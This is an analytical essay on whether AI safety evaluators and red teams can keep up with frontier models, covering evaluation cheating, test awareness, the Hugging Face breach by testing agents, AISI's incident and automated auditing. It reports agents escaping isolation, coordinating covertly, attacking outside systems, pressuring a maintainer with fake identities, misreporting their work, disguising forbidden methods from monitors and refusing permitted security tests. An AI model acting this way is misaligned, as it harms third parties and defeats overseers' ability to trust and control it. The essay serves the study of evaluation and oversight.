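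METR decided that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. METR, an independent tester, therefore had to rely partly on figures from the company whose model it was testing.

More staff could have helped METR repair its tasks or write new ones, but they could not have recovered a reliable horizon from the existing results. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts may affect how often models cheat, so the tests may be part of the problem.

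In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of test attempts. The American centre, CAISI, also found successful cheating in its own tests and had people confirm each case it reported.

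More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often in AISI's tests. AISI thinks the cheating rate depends heavily on how developers train their models. Even if the rate stays the same, more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging. One model was so persistent in a faulty test that it tried to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

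Asking models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was not enough either, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. When they did consider whether an action would be cheating, they sometimes went ahead anyway.

AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating, and treats its counts as minimums because the model can miss cases. Staff also read records themselves before AISI publishes a capability result. AISI says this checking slows its work, and warns that testers under pressure to keep up with rapid releases may not have time to do it properly. Cheating therefore adds to the human workload, which the previous section's evidence on computing power did not measure.

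### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is a different problem, because there may be no broken rule for testers to find. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Testers will see it misbehave in 2% of tests, while users who present it with situations that don't look like tests will see it misbehave 10% of the time. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would measure the 2% more precisely, but that figure would still understate how often the model misbehaves for those users.

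AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, says that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. In April, AISI described an experiment in which it put an AI agent in an isolated testing environment and tried to conceal where the agent was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

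There is less evidence that models use this ability to hide what they can do. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It found none, although in a few cases models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. AISI looked for models that reasoned openly about underperforming, so it could have missed models that underperformed without writing about it.

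Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an AISI report that criticised many deception tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. If a model acts differently after mentioning a test, researchers can't conclude that awareness of the test was the cause without a comparison in which only that awareness changes.

For its May report, AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. It concluded that existing ways of overseeing AI largely work for today's systems but depend on features that may not last. For example, many models still reason in text that people can read, but new designs could let them reason without producing any. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. They also disagreed about whether staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave are meaningful evidence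 of how it will act elsewhere.

METR's assessment of Sol shows why a good test result is harder to trust when a model may know it is being tested. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get round restrictions, and METR had seen the model reason about its test environment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such obvious misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

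A cleaner record could be a worse sign. METR is concerned that training could produce it either by making a model better behaved or by making it better at evading the people and systems that monitor it. According to METR, traditional tests before release can't tell these apart, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

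## Have red teams kept pace so far?

A red team keeps pace if it finishes its tests before a model's release, finds dangerous abilities before outsiders do, and produces results that change what the developer does. A team can meet only some of these criteria, for example if it finishes every test on time but the developer releases the model unchanged.

### How much time do testers get?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* says that by 2025 they sometimes had less than a week. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds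 that testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources.

When Obsolete, an outlet that covers AI, asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out the precautions OpenAI takes at each level of risk. The framework's effectiveness depends on the quality of the test results, so it doesn't show whether testers had enough time.

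A shorter testing window does not always mean worse testing. Developers now release models more often, and Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) covers four releases in one year. Six months of testing for each would have meant two models in testing at any moment. Anthropic's team planned its tests in advance, aimed to automate more of the testing and analysis, and said its ability to run evaluations was advancing rapidly. A week of testing in 2025 may therefore have achieved more than a week in 2023. If the Financial Times' sources were right, though, any such gains at OpenAI evidently did not make up for the lost time.

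Outside testers made the same complaint to Axios 15 months later, and usage limits on their shared access made the problem worse. Under a hypothetical limit of 1 million tokens a minute, running AISI's 71 hacking puzzles five times each, at up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could take about 12 days of continuous use. If five testing organisations shared that limit equally, each would need about two months, however many people it employed.

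Chris Canal of EquiStamp raised the problem of buying secret software flaws for a harder test, and one AI company told him that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would save money, but the model would look for weaknesses in other people's systems. Testing went wrong in this way at both OpenAI and AISI that same month.

Good access does not guarantee a usable result either. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning. It published its assessment but could not give a reliable time horizon because the model had cheated too often.

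### Which shortages could hiring fix?

More staff would not make outside testers more independent. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest.

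More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. They also say AI companies should not own evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the evaluators' findings.

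Company employees may also have reasons to be careful about talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, outside evaluators learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

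Money is a smaller problem than it was, at least for METR. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The commitments may cover several years, but METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so its funding has probably grown faster than its workforce.

Staff may become the tighter limit as companies give outside evaluators more access. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI then signed with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months. If Apollo did the same at all six companies at once, it would need 36 people, nearly twice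 the 19 that McAleese counted at Apollo in 2025.

The November agreements also address Marius Hobbhahn's complaint that testing before release comes too late. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo will get access to versions of models saved during training. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

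Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### Finding abilities in advance

Anthropic's red team is an example of testers who saw a danger coming. In the year before March 2025, the share of problems that Anthropic's best model solved on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from about 5% to about a third. The company's models also went from below expert level to well above it on questions about virology experiments.

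The team also tested whether models could carry out a complete attack on a simulated network of about 50 computers. The models could not do it alone, but with a toolkit built by researchers they reproduced an attack similar to a known theft of personal data. Anthropic warned that models might soon not need such a toolkit. About a year later, its Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

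Anthropic judged in 2025 that its models did not yet pose a substantially higher risk to national security but were getting closer to needing stricter safeguards, which it was already investing in. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in presenting its testing as adequate, but the warning about network attacks proved correct.

Testers cannot predict when a model will hack without permission just from knowing that it can hack. In July 2026, two organisations missed unauthorised hacking in tests they were running themselves.

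### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Many of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents turned an internal service for installing software into a message board, used the same service to reach the internet, and shared what they had learned. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

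OpenAI's staff had seen warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier version of the message board and others going online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the test, but the on-call staff let the test continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the installation service, responders took it offline and fixed some of its weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling that response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

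Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day before the alert that OpenAI's on-call staff decided not to act on fully. Because OpenAI had reported obvious misbehaviour, METR inferred that OpenAI would notice anything worse. Events over the next few weeks showed that METR could not safely infer this about OpenAI's internal tests.

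#### Was the problem a lack of staff?

OpenAI staff noticed the behaviour in May and investigated it in June, but they either misjudged it or did not get the information to the people who needed it. A larger team could have made the same mistakes, so the missed warnings do not suggest that OpenAI had too few people watching.

The amount of activity is better evidence of a staffing problem. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and afterwards invited two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Reading every message and file at 30 seconds each would take one person almost 15 working weeks.

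The three investigators had six days on site, up from the two that OpenAI originally planned. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to review about 1,300 very long records of agent activity. More investigators could have checked more of that work. But no realistic number of people could have read all the agent activity as it happened, so automatic monitoring would still have been necessary.

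More human work might also have made the test itself safer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some were impossible because the software flaw could not be exploited in the way the task required. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Removing the impossible tasks would have required skilled checking, since it isn't always obvious whether a flaw can be exploited.

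Poor containment was a more direct cause. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents but gave them a shared service that could reach the internet. Its technical report also says that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. When testers measure a model's abilities, they have good reason to switch off safeguards that would block it, but a monitor that only raised an alarm would not have affected the results.

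OpenAI has since tightened isolation and expanded monitoring. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The investigation also shows how dependence on a company can affect outside testers. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They stand by their conclusions and say they noted every important removal. But they acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

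### AISI's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar mistake it made later that month. It was testing seven models on simulated networks, with internet access allowed and the developers' protections against hacking switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

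In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several attempts came close to succeeding.

AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring for this test. It noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. As at OpenAI, some tasks were faulty, and agents wrongly believed they could not solve them without going beyond the rules. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

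That admission is the closest match in these incidents to what the resource-gap argument predicts, because capability rose while a safety procedure stayed the same. AISI's remedies need some staff time, but they are mainly tighter internet controls, live monitoring and more checks on tasks.

OpenAI's response to a smaller incident in September suggests that monitoring can improve quickly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent in training got around its network restrictions and used a public chatbot. The table compares this response with those in July.

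| Incident | From the start of the behaviour to the alert | From the alert to stopping the run |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | 8 days | OpenAI began stopping runs the same day |
| AISI's test, July | About 3 days | Within an hour |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours |

The September case was simpler, and the first row leaves out the warnings OpenAI received before the attack. Even so, an alert after 15 minutes is a large improvement. But stopping the run took ten times as long as detecting the problem, which leaves a fast agent plenty of time to do damage.

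### Did test results change decisions?

OpenAI's own tests changed two of its releases in 2026. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's policy, "critical" means that a model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

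OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying customers due to follow within days. A few days is too short for the first group to reveal much about the model. More importantly, only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful hacking abilities.

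The test result may not be the only reason OpenAI slowed Astra. The company did so less than three weeks after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when it was already reviewing its safety practices. The same result might have had less effect a few months earlier.

The second case involved behaviour more than ability. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for these behaviours.

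Some of this was a side effect of progress elsewhere, as the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI shelved the model, a planned product, because of a test result, which is stronger evidence that it takes testing seriously than a promise would be. The evidence still comes largely from OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the results were or whether a slightly better model would have passed.

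Outside testers have had less visible influence. Anthropic says that tests by the British and American government institutes informed its decision about which safety level to apply to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but does not say whether it would have decided differently without them. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI found a universal jailbreak. These cases show that outside tests have contributed to safeguards, but not that they have delayed or stopped a release.

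The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for such effects across the field. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. For each of the 179 findings of significant risk, they searched for a specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a model change or a new safeguard. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86%).

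Companies may have fixed some of the problems behind the 86% of findings with no documented response, because fixes made quietly or without crediting the tester would fall into that group. The study also covers academic research, and a paper about a model that is already on the market cannot affect its original release. But the public cannot rely on fixes that nobody can verify, and for most of the serious findings there was no public sign that testing had made a difference.

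Governments did not fill the gap. Casper and his co-authors found that policymakers had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings and had taken binding action in only one case.

### How well have red teams done?

Outside testers have not kept pace on the first measure. They had too little time with new models in both 2025 and 2026, and their access was often too limited to test thoroughly even in that time. OpenAI's extra testing of Astra shows that a developer can allow more time when it chooses to. The November agreements may help, but no results have appeared yet.

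The record on finding dangers first is mixed. Anthropic's red team saw the growth in hacking ability well in advance. But OpenAI and AISI were slow to notice that agents in their own tests were using that ability against outsiders, and Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI did.

Red teams have done best on the third measure, but mainly when they work for the developer. OpenAI restricted one model and shelved another because of its own tests, while outside findings rarely led to a documented response. Hiring more outside testers would produce more findings, but companies would not have to act on them.

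## Can AI systems do enough of the safety work?

The worked example of the coverage model kept output per worker constant. If AI systems can do safety work, that assumption is badly wrong, because every gain in capability also gives testers more capable help. Safety resources would then grow along with the problem, even without new hires. This is the most serious objection to the resource-gap argument, and it targets premise 4, the claim that output per worker can't rise fast enough to make up for slow hiring.

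AI companies are relying on the objection being right. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, says that every major company plans, once AI becomes really dangerous, to use AI itself to work out how to make it safe.

In the worked example, with a workload exponent of 0.5, the plan needs to raise output per worker by 134% a year just to keep coverage steady.

### How fast is AI labour growing?

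Forethought's Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the cognitive labour of AI models grows more than twentyfold a year. Their estimate combines growth in the computing power used to train models, growth in the computing power used to run them, and gains in efficiency.

If AI could do all safety work and safety received a constant share of this labour, the amount of safety work done would grow twentyfold a year without any hiring. Coverage would hold steady at a workload exponent of 1.4, compared with 0.09 in the example without AI. If the continuous growth rate were half as high, the break-even exponent would still be 0.72.

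MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that AI labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. Critics object that the two figures measure different things. The AI figure includes better algorithms and more computing power, while the human figure leaves out the better tools researchers get every year, including AI itself. Defenders reply that extra computing power can immediately become extra AI workers, whereas people can make only limited use of it and take years to train.

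The figure of 500 also depends on comparing annual percentage increases. Growth of 25-fold a year is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times an increase of 4%. If we compare continuous growth rates instead, 3.2 and 0.04, the ratio is only about 80.

The coverage model can include AI systems as extra workers or as tools that raise the output of existing workers, as long as it doesn't count them twice. The objection succeeds only if the extra labour produces finished safety work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure measures only the supply of labour. The growth in that supply may also slow, since companies would probably spend less on computing power if algorithms stopped improving.

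### Automated researchers on ten known problems

The best evidence that AI can do safety research comes from an experiment in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs).

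For each problem, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read and build on one another's results, but they could not copy answers from a more capable model.

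The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each problem with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another would have an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 16%. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

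The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours each, and their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents working for that long at $4 an hour each would cost $128, not counting the chips, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

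The comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Only four of the seven problems had a human idea that scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, and on those four the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest, and they add that researchers at the leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

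A second comparison is better evidence of how much human help the agents need. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's suggestion of where to start seems to add little for problems of this kind.

Before the agents could start, people also had to identify each problem, build benchmarks for it and check that the benchmarks worked. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, their solution did not carry over to others, so each problem needed several. Chen and colleagues say the approach is weak on new and rare failures, because the agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark.

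Slow experiments are another weakness. Five agents working in parallel can complete 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for three days, the same five agents would need 90 days to test 150 methods. Chen and colleagues worry that work on such problems may advance more slowly than capability research, where researchers get feedback more easily.

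### How much do automated auditors find?

Finding an unknown problem is harder than reducing a known one. An automated auditor is an AI agent that questions another model, invents situations for it, and looks for signs of misbehaviour. Petri, a widely used auditor from 2025, turns a short instruction into a long conversation that includes simulated tools. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), an earlier system of auditing agents helped test Claude Opus 4 before its release.

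In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often such an auditor succeeds. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

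| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and many varied openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |

More tools did not always help. The investigator sometimes barely used a tool or could not tell useful evidence from noise. In the two most successful setups, another AI model wrote the varied openings and texts in bulk.

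The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and it did little better than plain chat when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A dangerous model that had learned to hide its aims might be more like these harder cases.

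Sheshadri and colleagues found that the audit's failures depended on the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator noticed an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but an unusual tendency to defer to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, the figures were 37 and 41. Running the same audit three times would therefore probably find fewer than 93% of the hidden behaviours, the share expected if each audit had an independent 58% chance of success. Combining different auditors may help more than repeating the same audit.

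The success rates don't measure false alarms. An investigation can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, and every model in the experiment had something to find, whereas most models in practice might not. Suppose 5% of 1,000 models have a hidden problem, and an auditor finds 58% of these problems but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the other models. It would raise 29 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and somebody would have to tell them apart.

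Automation can increase the human workload, as content moderation shows. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, point out that automated filters can wrongly flag acceptable posts, leaving moderators with more to review and less time for harmful posts. They want automation to support red-teamers instead of replacing them, for example by producing many variations of an expert's prompt. They base their case on this analogy, not on measurements of red teams.

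Automated testers can also be bad at acting maliciously, which some safety tests require. *ANCHOR* reports that when existing auditors are asked to play a malicious user, they either refuse or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) also found refusals when they compared AI agents on security tasks in *Beyond Success Rate*. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at a set of hacking challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106.

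Sol solved 9% of the challenges before OpenAI verified the testers' account and 87% in a later run, after verification. Other conditions may have changed between the runs, but the result suggests that outside red teams could depend on AI companies for permission to use AI labour, as they already do for access to the models they test.

### Work that people still have to check

If people have to do part of every job, AI can raise total output only so far, however fast it is. Suppose a safety test takes ten hours of work, one of which a person must do. If AI does the other nine hours' work instantly, a person who used to complete one test in ten hours can complete ten in the same time. Further improvements in AI can't raise that number, because each test still needs an hour of human work.

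In general, if a share h of the work must stay human and AI does the rest s times as fast, output per worker rises by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

With h at 10%, AI that works ten times as fast raises output 5.3-fold, and AI that works a hundred times as fast raises it 9.2-fold. If staff numbers stay constant, output can't rise more than tenfold, however fast the AI works.

The next table shows how long the largest possible gain would last if the whole gain arrived at once, capability grew eightfold a year, staff grew by 21% a year and the workload exponent were 0.5.

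| Share that must stay human | Largest possible rise in output | Time until coverage is back at its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25-fold | 3 months |
| 50% | 2-fold | 10 months |
| 10% | 10-fold | 2.7 years |
| 1% | 100-fold | 5.4 years |

Cutting the human share from 10% to 1% delays the resource gap by only another 2.7 years. To keep coverage steady permanently on these assumptions, the human time needed for each piece of work would have to fall by 57% every year. So a fixed human share, however small, only delays the gap. At a workload exponent of 0.2, though, a 10% share would delay it by about ten years.

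*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of pressure on human checking at a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. By April 2026, developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

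| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments rose by roughly 70%, close to the 50% growth in reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. Careful human checking therefore grew roughly in line with the number of people, which is consistent with the resource-gap argument. Most of the other pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

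The company suffered no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. If automated review can replace human review, the human share can keep falling and the limit in the first table need not apply.

But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They studied one company, which had newer software than most and no limits on AI spending. People also tend to notice ordinary bugs when software breaks, whereas a mistake in a safety test may cause no visible failure until a dangerous model is in use.

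People can save time by spot-checking AI work. Suppose AI agents complete 10,000 pieces of safety work, 1% of them contain a serious error, and people check a random 100. If the checkers always recognise an error, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only one error in ten, the chance falls to about 10%. They would then probably conclude that the work was sound, even though about 100 pieces contained serious errors.

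Checkers also need practice to recognise errors. Zhang and colleagues note that content moderators built specialist knowledge over time, for example in identifying terrorist material. If AI takes over the routine parts of red-teaming, fewer people may develop the skill to judge the difficult cases.

### What if the checker has the same blind spots?

An AI reviewer can miss errors for the same reason that an AI researcher makes them. Suppose 50 safety studies each contain a serious error. An independent reviewer who catches 90% of the errors would miss five. An AI reviewer that shares the researcher's misunderstandings might catch only half and miss 25. A second copy of that reviewer would probably miss most of the same 25, so adding AI labour would do little to improve the check.

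In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor that looked for cheating. The monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it had written training data that imitated a benchmark, or had disguised a forbidden method to get it past review.

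None of the final methods came from an attempt the monitor had flagged. But the 2.4% counts only what one copy of Opus noticed in other copies, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The unseen benchmarks are better evidence that the gains were real, because they did not depend on Opus noticing anything.

Much safety research has no such benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a programme in which each generation of AI helps align the next. AI agents might deliberately sabotage the research, or they might fail to find a solution, which people would at least know about. The paper concentrates on a third possibility, that even without bad intentions, the research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. The developer would then wrongly believe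 that the next model was safe.

They expect this because parts of alignment research involve vague questions that people judge unreliably. One example might be whether a model's good behaviour in tests will continue after it gains new abilities. More AI labour could then produce more studies with the same error, and people might mistake the agreement among these studies for strong evidence.

But people and AI systems do not always miss the same things. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compares human experts with automated auditors that look for mistakes in tests of AI agents. In one case, the official solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five AI models flagged this, but the experts missed it. In another, the experts added a formatting rule that the test arguably did not need. Faulty tasks contributed to the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, so this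 kind of checking might prevent real harm. A person would have to confirm only the suspected faults.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Automation could also find flaws faster than people can fix them. Suppose an AI system finds 1,000 real flaws a month in widely used software, and the maintainers can review and install only 100 repairs a month. After a year, 10,800 known flaws would remain unfixed. AI could write the repairs too, but the maintainers would still have to decide whether each one was safe to install.

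Better detection can leave maintainers worse off for a while, because attackers with similar tools may find the same flaws. But even a growing list of flaws is useful if maintainers repair the most dangerous ones first.

Testing an AI's skill at finding flaws therefore isn't enough to predict its effect on security. BountyBench (Zhang et al., 2025) uses 25 real software systems to test agents separately on detecting a new flaw, exploiting a known one and repairing it. A developer could use scores from tests like these to see whether detection was improving faster than repair, though the scores would not show how quickly people install the repairs.

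The Belfer Center study found that AI safety already has a gap of this kind without much automation. An automated red team that produced ten times as many reports would not change the companies' reasons for acting on them.

Chen and colleagues' agents could produce a promising repair for some kinds of misbehaviour within hours, but only when people had already described the problem and learned to measure it. AI labour may therefore fix well-understood problems quickly, leaving a shortage of people to find unfamiliar ones.

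### Does extra computing power help attackers more?

Attackers can also use AI labour, and may get more from each extra dollar than defenders do. Kassianik and colleagues compared agents on 39 hacking challenges and on 31 defensive questions from a public competition. To answer the defensive questions, the agents had to search records of two past cyberattacks and work out what the attackers had done.

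The researchers used completed attempts to calculate what the score would have been if each attempt had stopped after spending 80 cents. The table compares this score with the score at the full budget of $2.10. It also shows what share of the remaining gap to a perfect score the extra money closed, because a model that starts near 100% has little room to improve.

| Model | Hacking score | Share of gap closed | Defence score | Share of gap closed |
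|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 42% | 91.3% to 93.9% | 30% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 43% | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 30% | 74.1% to 81.0% | 27% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that an agent can use a larger budget in hacking to try again after a false start, but in an investigation it often spends the extra money on further searches after overlooking the key evidence. DeepSeek made 4,938 tool calls on the defensive questions with a budget twice as large again, but scored 73.9%, while Opus scored 93.9% with 603 calls.

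The evidence that attackers have a general advantage is weaker than that explanation suggests. GPT-5.5 gained more points in defence than in hacking. For both GPT-5.5 and Opus, the difference between the two tasks shrinks after adjusting for how much room each model had to improve on each task. The difference is clear only for DeepSeek.

The defensive questions are also old and public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Opus scored 50% without access to the records. Extra computing power can't add much when a model has already memorized the answer. The questions cover only the investigation of past attacks, so the results do not show how much computing power helps an agent repair software or strengthen an AI model's safeguards.

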